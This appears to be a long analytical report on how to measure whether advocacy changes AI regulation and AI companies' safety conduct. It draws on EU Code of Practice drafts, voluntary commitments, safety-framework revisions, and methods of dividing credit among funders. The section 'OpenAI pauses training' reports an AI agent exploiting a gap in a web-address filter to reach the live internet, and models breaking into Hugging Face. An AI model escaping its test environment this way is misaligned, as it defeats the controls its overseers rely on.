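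Software that places submissions on a policy scale can also misplace them. Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) compared automated estimates with careful reading of submissions to a consultation on carbon dioxide emissions from cars, and found fairly limited agreement. AI policy adds another problem, because a company that supports audits and one that opposes them may both write at length about "rigorous, risk-based evaluation". Someone should therefore read at least a sample of the submissions to check the software's placements.

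### What the texts leave out

A group may ask for something the regulator was already going to do. Experienced advocates hear what is likely to succeed and may concentrate on it, a problem Judge-Lord raises in *Policy Influence* for estimates of what public pressure campaigns achieve. Timing can also mislead. *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying* (2024) reports that lobbying spending in US states rises in the years when legislatures must pass a budget. Lobbying and policy changes would therefore tend to coincide even if the lobbying had no effect.

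A programme can make a fairer comparison by holding back some of its drafting suggestions. If it has 20 that it values about equally, it can choose ten at random to raise with the regulator. Suppose the final rule includes four of those ten and three of the ten held back. The programme's best estimate of its own effect is then one extra suggestion adopted, not the four successes it would naturally report. Ten suggestions per group are far too few for a reliable answer, since detecting a rise in adoption from 30% to 40% takes about 350 in each group. Several organisations could pool their suggestions over a few years, though other groups may still raise the ones held back.

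Two documents can also match because their authors copied from the same source. A nonprofit's comment and an agency's rule might both take a definition from a technical standard, an earlier state law or a company's published policy. Searching older documents for the shared wording takes little effort and should come before any claim of influence.

Some of the most effective lobbying blocks a proposal, leaving no adopted text to compare. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin of the positions organisations took on each bill. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially lobbying against them. It did not win votes in committee, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. These are correlations, and opponents may have picked weak bills. But if the pattern is causal, a study of votes or enacted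 laws would miss much of the influence. The evaluator therefore needs a list that includes proposals that stalled, such as withdrawn drafts and rules an agency announced but never proposed, as well as those that passed.

Private meetings cause a similar gap. In the United States, off-the-record contacts sometimes change a rule before the agency proposes it, and may help stop other rules altogether. Comparing the proposal with the final rule would miss both effects. Preference attainment is based on the outcome, so it can detect influence from these meetings, but only if the evaluator knows what the group wanted and has a baseline from before the meeting.

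Logeart (2025) found that organisations with access to EU policymakers were more likely to get what they lobbied for, and that the link was stronger for those with more meetings or more senior contacts. Logeart used turnover among policymakers to test whether this was due to connections or information, since a group should become less successful when its contacts leave office only if it relied on those contacts. Logeart concludes that political connections, rather than the information groups supply, explain most of the effect. If that also holds for AI, a briefing programme may change a rule mainly through the relationships it builds, and the same material would achieve much less if sent to policymakers who don't know the group.

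Researchers also often find no link between lobbying and policy. The political scientist David Lowery cautions against reading such null findings as proof that lobbying is powerless, partly because groups may also lobby to attract new members or satisfy existing ones, a point Dür cites. Opposing efforts can also cancel out. If an AI safety group would move a rule 10 points towards stricter audits and an industry group would move it 10 points back, the rule stays the same and neither group appears to have had any influence.

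The people running any failed programme can claim that it prevented something worse, so that claim needs its own evidence. A dated industry request to delete the audit section, together with an internal draft in which staff had deleted it, would be good evidence. Without such evidence, the evaluator should report finding no effect and state how large an effect the study could have missed.

### Consultations on AI

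Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information through public comments. But the study didn't measure how regulators used the comments. The next step would be to check which of the cited sources appear in the guidance and reports agencies later issued, and whether the agencies' recommendations changed.

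*Lost in Translation* (2025) looks more directly at whether governments changed their AI policies after consulting the public. Colombia's government said that citizens' opinions and suggestions had improved its AI roadmap. But it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content, and did not indicate what had changed in response. In the United States, an official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration said the agency had "listened to concerns" about open-source AI, but the agency's report did not show how the comments had affected its content.

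Australia's government did more to connect requests with decisions, matching public concerns to specific measures. One of these, a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards, answered calls for specialist oversight. The matching makes influence easier to check but does not establish it, because a government that had already decided to appoint experts could cite the same submissions. A plan for the group dated before the consultation would be strong evidence that the submissions did not prompt it.

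### External testing in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it in several public drafts, so readers can follow how each draft handled whether developers of the most capable models must let outsiders test those models before release. The Act leaves this open, since Recital 114, part of its explanatory preamble, allows internal or external testing.

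| Text | External testing before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Developers will ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Developers must obtain an external assessment |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Developers must use independent external evaluators, with two exemptions |

The wording from the first draft appears in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final requirement is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

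The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a poor guide to what its drafters had settled. It states that adopting a suggestion at that stage did not guarantee it a place in the final Code, and that the drafters might not yet have worked on the parts they had left unchanged.

In response to the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, the European think tank interface (2025) called for mandatory external assessment before release. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the drafters to make external assessment optional and to encourage it only if a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked its own expertise, and qualified assessors were available. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* noted that some technology industry bodies also objected to "burdensome"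 external assessments.

Suppose 0 means that developers choose freely, as under the Act, and 100 means that every model needs external testing. An evaluator might place the first draft at 90 and the final Code, with its exemptions, at 75. The formula used by Dür and colleagues then gives opposite answers depending on the baseline.

| | Preferred position | Score against the Act | Score against the first draft |
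|---|---|---|---|
| interface | 100 | +75 | −15 |
| *Key Considerations* | 10 | −55 | +15 |

When the adopted text is compared with the Act, the think tank won and the group behind the submission lost. The results reverse when the text is compared with the first draft. Neither comparison shows that either group influenced the text. Both were responding to the third draft, so their documents cannot explain anything the drafters changed before March 2025. The requirement dates from the first draft, and the drafters may well have wanted it from the start. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

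interface was asking the drafters to keep something they had already written. It may therefore have got what was coming anyway, or it may have helped to stop a deletion. It called the issue "fiercely contested", which suggests that deletion was a real possibility, but the published texts would look the same in either case. Notes of the drafters' discussions in the spring of 2025 could settle the matter.

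The drafters kept external evaluation compulsory, contrary to the submission's main request. The exemption for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator resembles the submission's condition that assessors be available. The resemblance would suggest influence only if the exemption first appeared after the third draft and nobody else had asked for it. The drafters could also have noticed the shortage of qualified assessors themselves, since it was an obvious practical problem.

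Besides the working groups, the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* listed workshops where developers could make their case. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and concludes that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the Code. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its evidence that companies had access is stronger than its evidence that they had influence. The count of industry meetings with UK ministers is also better evidence of access than of influence. The companies won at most a partial concession on external testing.

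The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that feedback led to "substantial changes", but does not attribute particular changes to particular groups. Doing so would have made each group's influence easier to study. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) had asked respondents for their opinion of each measure separately. With those answers, the respondents' names and workshop attendance lists, researchers could score many organisations on dozens of measures and test whether developers who attended the workshops got more of what they wanted than those who only filled in the survey.

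## Telling whether companies changed their conduct

The drafters of the EU Code published each draft, so outsiders could see how the external testing requirement changed. AI companies seldom publish drafts. They also make several kinds of commitment, some of which require much less of them than others.

| Outcome | What an outsider can observe | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| A statement, such as a signed letter | The wording, the date and who signed | Whether anyone changed a plan because of it |
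| A written policy, such as a safety framework | Each published version, including its footnotes | Drafts, rejected clauses and exceptions that managers granted |
| A resource or release decision, such as a delayed product | Announced dates, securities filings, job advertisements | The original schedule, the budget and the options executives turned down |
| Sustained conduct, such as testing every model before release | Repeated test reports, incidents, outside audits | Skipped tests, overruled objections and models that only staff use |

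A company's statement is an intermediate outcome, while a delayed release is a decision outcome because it costs the company money. Written policies fall between the two, though California has made them more binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, but that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Lawyers may also write vaguer frameworks to avoid fines.

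By August 2026 all the leading AI companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or offered new models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped development. An organisation that helped write the letter could count the signatures without inside information. To show that the letter delayed a model, it would need the company's release schedule from before the company signed.

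### Policies that stay on paper

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the policies help with the work. When a policy gets in the way, managers keep it officially but carry on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The result is symbolic adoption, where an organisation has a policy on paper but doesn't do what it promises. For example, an AI company might set up a committee to review every new model but give it no power to delay a release. The managers may have sincerely meant to follow the committee's advice until it clashed with a launch date.

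The American chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice, in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of companies inside and outside the programme. Members did not cut their emissions faster than non-members, and may have cut them more slowly. Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so the code might still have had some effect. The comparison was possible only because factories had to report their emissions to the government whether or not they had joined, whereas AI companies report nothing as uniform as tonnes of a chemical.

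It is easier to check whether a company published a policy it promised than whether it follows that policy. Twenty companies signed the commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which included publishing a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026. This count does not show whether the other twelve companies follow their frameworks.

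### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two researchers agreed 76% of the time, which is only moderately good, since they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

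The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among the companies with zero in the text but has full marks in the table.

A zero may only mean that a company did not disclose what it did. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their model weights, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish their evidence. Full marks can be just as uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many did so because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other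 actions had the opposite effect. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores do not measure whether the commitments changed companies' conduct. The researchers searched for actions since the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so some of the conduct they credited may predate the commitments. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which a company selling a model would normally do anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues think the first group probably scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

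An evaluator could better estimate the effect with difference-in-differences, by comparing how the scores of signatories and of similar companies that never signed changed between June 2023 and the end of 2024. But few comparable companies stayed out, and those that did may have expected to do badly.

### Comparing frameworks with practice

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so the benchmark is demanding, but the companies could score much higher by borrowing from one another.

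These scores describe what companies wrote, not what they did, but they help an evaluator work out which promises anyone could check. Most of the frameworks leave it unclear who would decide on major actions like pausing development, and they describe those actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which a company can hardly violate. If a briefing programme persuades a company to add a sentence like that, it has changed the policy without giving anyone a way to tell whether conduct changed too.

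The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest attempt to compare companies' safety frameworks with their practice. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public material and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, chose their own weights for the indicators, and gave written reasons. The institute averaged the grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported. For their safety frameworks, the same three companies got B−, C+ and C, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. On existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks, no company scored above D+.

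The reviewers found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. At xAI they found no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to release decisions. This comes close to symbolic adoption, because a company can adopt such a threshold without changing what it releases.

The grades are less useful for measuring the effect of a briefing. Each grade combines a company's written policy with its behaviour, and the institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody can trace a change in grade to a particular act. A company's rank can also shift because other companies changed. When xAI fell from fourth to seventh, Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the seven reviewers is the president of Encode, which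 co-sponsored SB 53. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but a briefing programme run by an allied group should not rely on them as its only independent evidence.

### Following a policy through its versions

Companies revise their safety policies often, so a claim to have changed one needs a date and a version number. Outside lists quickly go out of date. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, has listed Anthropic's policy as version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026. Evaluators should therefore save every version on the day it appears, along with any document it refers to.

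Next, the evaluator breaks each version into separate commitments and records what triggers each one, what the company must then do, who decides, and which exceptions apply. Blinded coders can then mark every commitment as new, unchanged, stronger, weaker or gone. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

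Anthropic (2026) keeps one of the better logs. The page lists eight versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to May 2026 and links to marked-up comparisons for four of them. It doesn't link to one for Version 3.0, the biggest rewrite, so readers have to make that comparison themselves.

Small edits to a policy can change what it requires. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 14 May 2025, amended a footnote about the security standard for more capable models. The earlier footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that the standard had to stop, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first put the standard into practice the same month, just after making it easier to meet.

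Compliance can also appear to improve when a rule is loosened. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. That reason is fair, but anyone counting missed deadlines would mistake the extra time for progress.

Some companies have more than one policy. OpenAI has a voluntary Preparedness Framework and a newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and a clause removed from one may appear in the other. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

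### Anthropic removes a commitment

Suppose a group briefed Anthropic's leaders in the summer of 2023. That September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. The group might reasonably have recorded this as a success, but Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

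In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that it could not meet the strictest safeguards alone, that its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

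The commitment had been weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe a footnote in the 2023 version that let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version, from October 2024, extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. A careful evaluator would have recorded both the original exception and its expansion when they appeared.

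| Part of the old policy | Position after February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards are inadequate | Gone after 29 months, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause |
| Safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | In use since May 2025, and still a commitment |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Now a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Encouraging similar policies elsewhere | Eleven other companies have published one, but several have since weakened theirs |

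The claim about safeguards in the second row now looks like the better one. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build more accurate filters for blocking dangerous requests and answers. The only evidence for this is the company's own account, but the filters exist and are still in place after the rewrite. The group would now record a total failure if it had tracked only the pause, or an outdated success if it had stopped tracking in 2023.

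The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it. A group that expected one company's promise to spread to others should also count the other companies' retreats, if it can show that they were following Anthropic. But in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax its safeguards in response to competitors.

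Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, concluding that admitting real constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. The new version also requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, which should give outsiders more to check. Anthropic argues that a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason not to declare that the model has crossed it. A stricter commitment can therefore make the company's own reports less reliable.

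### OpenAI pauses training

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI stopped the run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), it then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its own system for other weaknesses by attacking it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed offline on 1 October.

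The pause counts as a decision outcome. OpenAI gave a specific reason for it: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It stopped the run after discovering that this assumption was false. If a nonprofit had met OpenAI's executives in June and warned them that a model might escape its test environment, the warning would have come true and the company would have done what the nonprofit wanted. But the incident would explain the timing of the pause even if the briefing had no effect.

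Several other things had happened in between. In July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported outside experts' argument that the company might already have reached the level of risk at which its own policy required it to "halt further development". In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its test environments, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stated that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a new procedure under which staff must pause a run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. By September, then, the company had recent experience of pausing training. It also had an embarrassing reason to do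 more than before, because Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the security upgrades it made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

The nonprofit's best chance of showing that it influenced OpenAI is in the details of the company's response. A single escape explains why OpenAI stopped one run better than it explains why the company extended the pause to all its most capable models, or took training offline afterwards. If the nonprofit had recommended those exact steps before 20 September, an internal plan that cited its advice would be strong evidence. So would an engineer's dated message proposing the wider pause because of the June meeting. Without such evidence, the nonprofit can truthfully say that it gave a warning and that events confirmed it, but not that the warning caused the pause.

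Comparing the company's responses to the two incidents would not be enough to confirm the nonprofit's claim. Suppose the nonprofit had held its meeting in August instead, and OpenAI had reacted faster in September than in July. That would fit the claim, but it would fit equally well if the company had learned from the July incident.

A pause can also be smaller than it sounds. To measure it, an evaluator would need to know how much computing power stood idle, whether staff moved it to other work, and whether later models came out behind schedule. To judge whether the change in conduct lasted, the evaluator would need to check separately whether training stayed offline. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating the models' alignment, the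 safeguards and the monitoring. People with that access might confirm that a safeguard is still in place a year later. Finding out why executives chose the safeguard would require a different assignment, with access to their messages and meeting minutes.

### Consultants, shareholders and courses for directors

The best evidence that outsiders can change how companies work comes from Indian textile mills. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, describes an experiment that offered free management consulting to firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month in each of 20 plants diagnosing problems. They stayed another four months in 14 of the plants, chosen at random, to help managers introduce better practices, such as recording the cause of every machine breakdown. The share of the 38 recommended practices that plants used rose by about 38 percentage points in those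 14 plants and by 12 points in the six that received only the diagnosis. Productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year.

For a briefing programme, the six comparison plants may be more instructive than the plants that received extra help. They had a month of expert attention and a detailed account of what was wrong, far more than a briefing provides, and they changed about a third as much as the plants with extra help. Some of that change might have happened anyway, but the trial can't show how much because every plant received at least the diagnosis. When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants that had received extra help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because managers had left or directors had no time, though they were still well ahead of the others.

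The consultants also recommended profitable practices. Many owners had not heard of them or doubted that they would make money, so information and practical help could persuade the owners to adopt them. An AI company, by contrast, may lose customers to a competitor if it delays a model to test it for longer, and its executives usually know the argument for testing already. The firms in the trial were also volunteers, 17 of the 66 that the researchers approached. The result probably applies best to cheap safeguards that a company is willing to adopt but has not yet adopted.

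Shareholders can apply more pressure than consultants, but their effect is harder to measure. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied a large investor's private efforts to change US companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Between 1999 and 2009, the investor made 2,152 attempts at 613 companies and achieved its aim in 18% of them. But the investor chose which companies to approach and had good reason to prefer those where it expected to succeed, so some companies might well have made the change anyway. Share prices outperformed after the successful attempts and not after the others, but a company with improving prospects may also find it easier to agree to a request. An investor with a long list of suitable companies could avoid most of this problem by randomly choosing which half to approach first.

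Company directors can take many courses on AI and cyber risk, but no published trial or evaluation appears to measure whether these courses change company decisions. For example, the US National Association of Corporate Directors offers a certificate in overseeing cyber risk that ends with an exam, but the exam only tests what directors have learned.

A trial would be fairly simple to run. If 400 companies applied for 200 places, a lottery could decide whose directors went first. A year later, the evaluator could ask all 400 whether the board had paid for an independent security test or given a named person the authority to shut down an AI system, and request the invoice or board minutes as proof. If most companies answered, a trial of this size could reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share taking one of these steps. It should offer places to whole boards, because a single director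 who attends may not persuade the rest. Annual reports would be a poor substitute for a trial. Listed US companies must describe how their boards oversee cyber risk, but a lawyer can write much the same paragraph whether or not anything has changed.

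## Dividing credit and estimating value for money

When a company adopts a safeguard or a legislature passes an audit law, several groups have usually asked for it. Suppose an audit law passed only because a think tank drafted a workable text and a campaign group won over the last few votes. Each group can truthfully tell its funders that the law would have failed without its work. A foundation that supports both groups and adds up their reports will count two laws instead of one.

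The total can also be too low. If either group could have secured the law alone, as in the earlier example of two organisations that gave an aide the same amendment, each group's separate effect is zero and the foundation counts no laws. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which either Newton or Leibniz would have invented without the other.

### Splitting the credit

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a result so that the shares always add up to the whole. Imagine that the groups join the effort one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever it adds when it joins. A group's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. For *n* groups, the value for group *i* is:

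φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(groups before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(groups before *i*)]

Here *v* is what a set of groups would achieve without the others (1 for a law, 0 for no law), and the sum covers all *n*! orders in which the groups can join. With two groups, there are only two orders.

| | Think tank joins first | Campaign group joins first | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law needs both | Think tank adds 0, campaign group adds 1 | Campaign group adds 0, think tank adds 1 | ½ |
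| Either is enough | Think tank adds 1, campaign group adds 0 | Campaign group adds 1, think tank adds 0 | ½ |

The shares can be unequal. Suppose the law needs a committee chair and at least one of the two groups. The three parties can join in six orders. The chair completes the winning combination in four of them and each group in one, so the chair gets two-thirds of the credit and each group gets one-sixth.

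An evaluator using the formula has to know what every combination of groups would have achieved. Ten groups make 1,024 combinations, and a single law provides direct evidence about only one of them. The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. In an invented example from Sempere, a government spends $60 million on vaccinations and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for half of those people, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for an eleventh for the same work, at $2.20 each. An advocacy group could similarly enlarge its share by treating a legislature as one party instead of as 51 members who voted yes.

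### Why fair shares don't show where to give

Suppose the audit bill has two well-funded backers, either of which could get it passed. Each would deserve half the credit, but giving either another $100,000 would achieve nothing. The same money might raise a neglected incident-reporting bill's chance of passing by a percentage point, even if the group behind it has never succeeded before. A funder choosing between the two bills needs to know how much an additional grant would improve each one's chance of passing.

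Sempere nevertheless recommends choosing projects by their Shapley value, because donors who each try to maximise their own separate effect can coordinate badly. For example, two donors might have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, and two others cost $1,000 each and produce 10 each. If each donor expects the other to support the large project, each will calculate a separate effect of 15 from supporting it and 10 from supporting a small one. Both will then choose the large project and produce 15 units together, when the two small projects would have produced 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so choosing by Shapley value would have led them to fund the small projects.

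However, if the first donor has already paid and can't get the money back, the second donor adds 15 units by completing the large project. Choosing by Shapley value would then lead to the worse option. Donors who can talk to each other should compare the total each joint plan would produce, and donors who can't should estimate what their own money would add, given what others will probably do. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit afterwards, for example when a foundation checks that its grantees' combined claims don't exceed what happened.

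### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

In 2011 the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former Senate policy director, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders might do better to evaluate advocates than individual acts of advocacy. They compared two American campaigns, for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, a lot of money and support from business. In 2010 Congress passed health care reform, but the carbon cap never reached the Senate floor, and Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. Tactics also stop working once everyone uses them, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls.

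They therefore wanted funders to spread their money over many groups and judge the results together over as long a period as possible. They also wanted funders to assess each group's "strategic capacity", meaning how well it reads political changes, understands its opponents and adapts. Teles added in a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, that people nearly always read too much into political victories, since a group with a terrible strategy may have been lucky.

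A simple example supports their doubts about single campaigns but also weakens the case for their alternative. Suppose a skilled group wins 10% of its campaigns and a mediocre one wins 5%. After ten campaigns each, the skilled group has a 65% chance of at least one win and the mediocre group has a 40% chance. Telling them apart reliably would take about 430 campaigns each. A funder who wants to judge skill therefore can't rely on counting laws and will probably rely on reputation instead.

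Teles and Schmitt consider a group's reputation in its field probably the most important thing for a funder to know, and the hardest to find out. They acknowledge that rivals judge too harshly and friends too generously, and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. Reputation can also replace evidence. A well-regarded group gets a grant, uses it to hire staff and meet more officials, and becomes better regarded, whether or not it has changed any decision.

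Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, writing for the Walton Family Foundation, replied in the same magazine, the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that funders can evaluate advocacy with verifiable data. They ask each grantee to state in advance who will change what, by when and by how much, and how anyone will know. Grantees can amend these measures through a formal process. These rules make it much harder to redefine success afterwards. But for a report on teacher quality, they chose to measure media coverage and downloads. They also treated the education secretary's citation of an earlier report as "clear and objective evidence" of the group's impact, though the secretary could just as easily have agreed already and cited the report for tactical reasons.

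Funders can also make expert judgement easier to check. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework for scoring a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, as an aid to judgement. Funders could also ask advocates for dated forecasts, such as a 30% chance that a committee will adopt an audit clause by June. A group can make dozens of forecasts a year, so its forecasting record builds up much faster than a record of laws passed. A good forecasting record would show that the group understands politics, but not that it can influence political decisions.

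### How grantmakers estimate policy work

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) looked for research on the overall returns from donors' attempts to change policy and was told that none existed. It also found that the largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to assess. Grantmakers therefore tend to build their estimates from a chain of assumptions.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has published its method for grants in global health and wellbeing, which do not include its AI grants. According to Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, the basic formula is:

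return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success / cost

Staff measure benefits in units equal to the value of one extra dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and a grant should return slightly over 2,000 units per dollar spent. They assume that most lasting benefits would eventually have come without the grant, so they count only the years by which the grant brings them forward, five by default. When several funders pay, each takes credit in proportion to its contribution. If staff don't know what the others paid, they estimate a share.

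Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* includes an estimate for a grant to develop a cheaper way of testing paint for lead, a project costing about $350,000. Staff gave the method's development 10% of the credit for the eventual benefits and the rest to others, such as the regulators who would use it. They assumed that the grant would make the method available eight years sooner and gave themselves 80% of the credit for its development. They estimated a return of about 6,500 times the cost.

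The 10% was a "speculative" assumption with a range of 5% to 20%. Varying it alone across that range gives a return of about 3,250 to 13,000. Open Philanthropy notes that the grant stays above the bar if only one assumption is set to its pessimistic value. But if the credit share, the chance that the method becomes a standard and the share of countries adopting it were all at the low end, the return would be about 1,300, which is below the bar.

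Staff also record predictions about their grants. Hickman reports that in a review of about 1,000 predictions, events that staff had thought about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time. This is reassuring about their forecasting, but a correct prediction that a law will pass does not show that the grant caused it to pass.

A model designed for policy appears in Founders Pledge's *Methodological Appendix* (2025), which a charitable adviser to entrepreneurs wrote for donors interested in US climate policy. It multiplies four quantities:

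- Importance is the amount of emissions at stake.
- Swayability measures how close the decision is. It peaks when the odds are even, just as one vote is most likely to decide a close election.
- Affectability measures how much donors can influence the decision.
- Additionality measures how far new money would add to existing funding instead of replacing it.

The researchers gave each quantity a range and drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. Many of the inputs are subjective, and some ranges are very wide. For example, affectability runs from 0.04 to 0.71 for the defence of one group of clean energy tax credits. The model is therefore more useful for ranking policies than for estimating the cost of a law.

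Founders Pledge also estimates how long a victory will last. It assumes a 50% chance of reversal every four years for a regulation or a law passed by a simple majority, and 10% for a law that needed 60% of the vote. After eight years, 25% of the regulations and simple-majority laws would survive, compared with 81% of the laws that needed 60%. An AI group that wins a rule the next president can cancel should reduce its estimate to reflect that risk.

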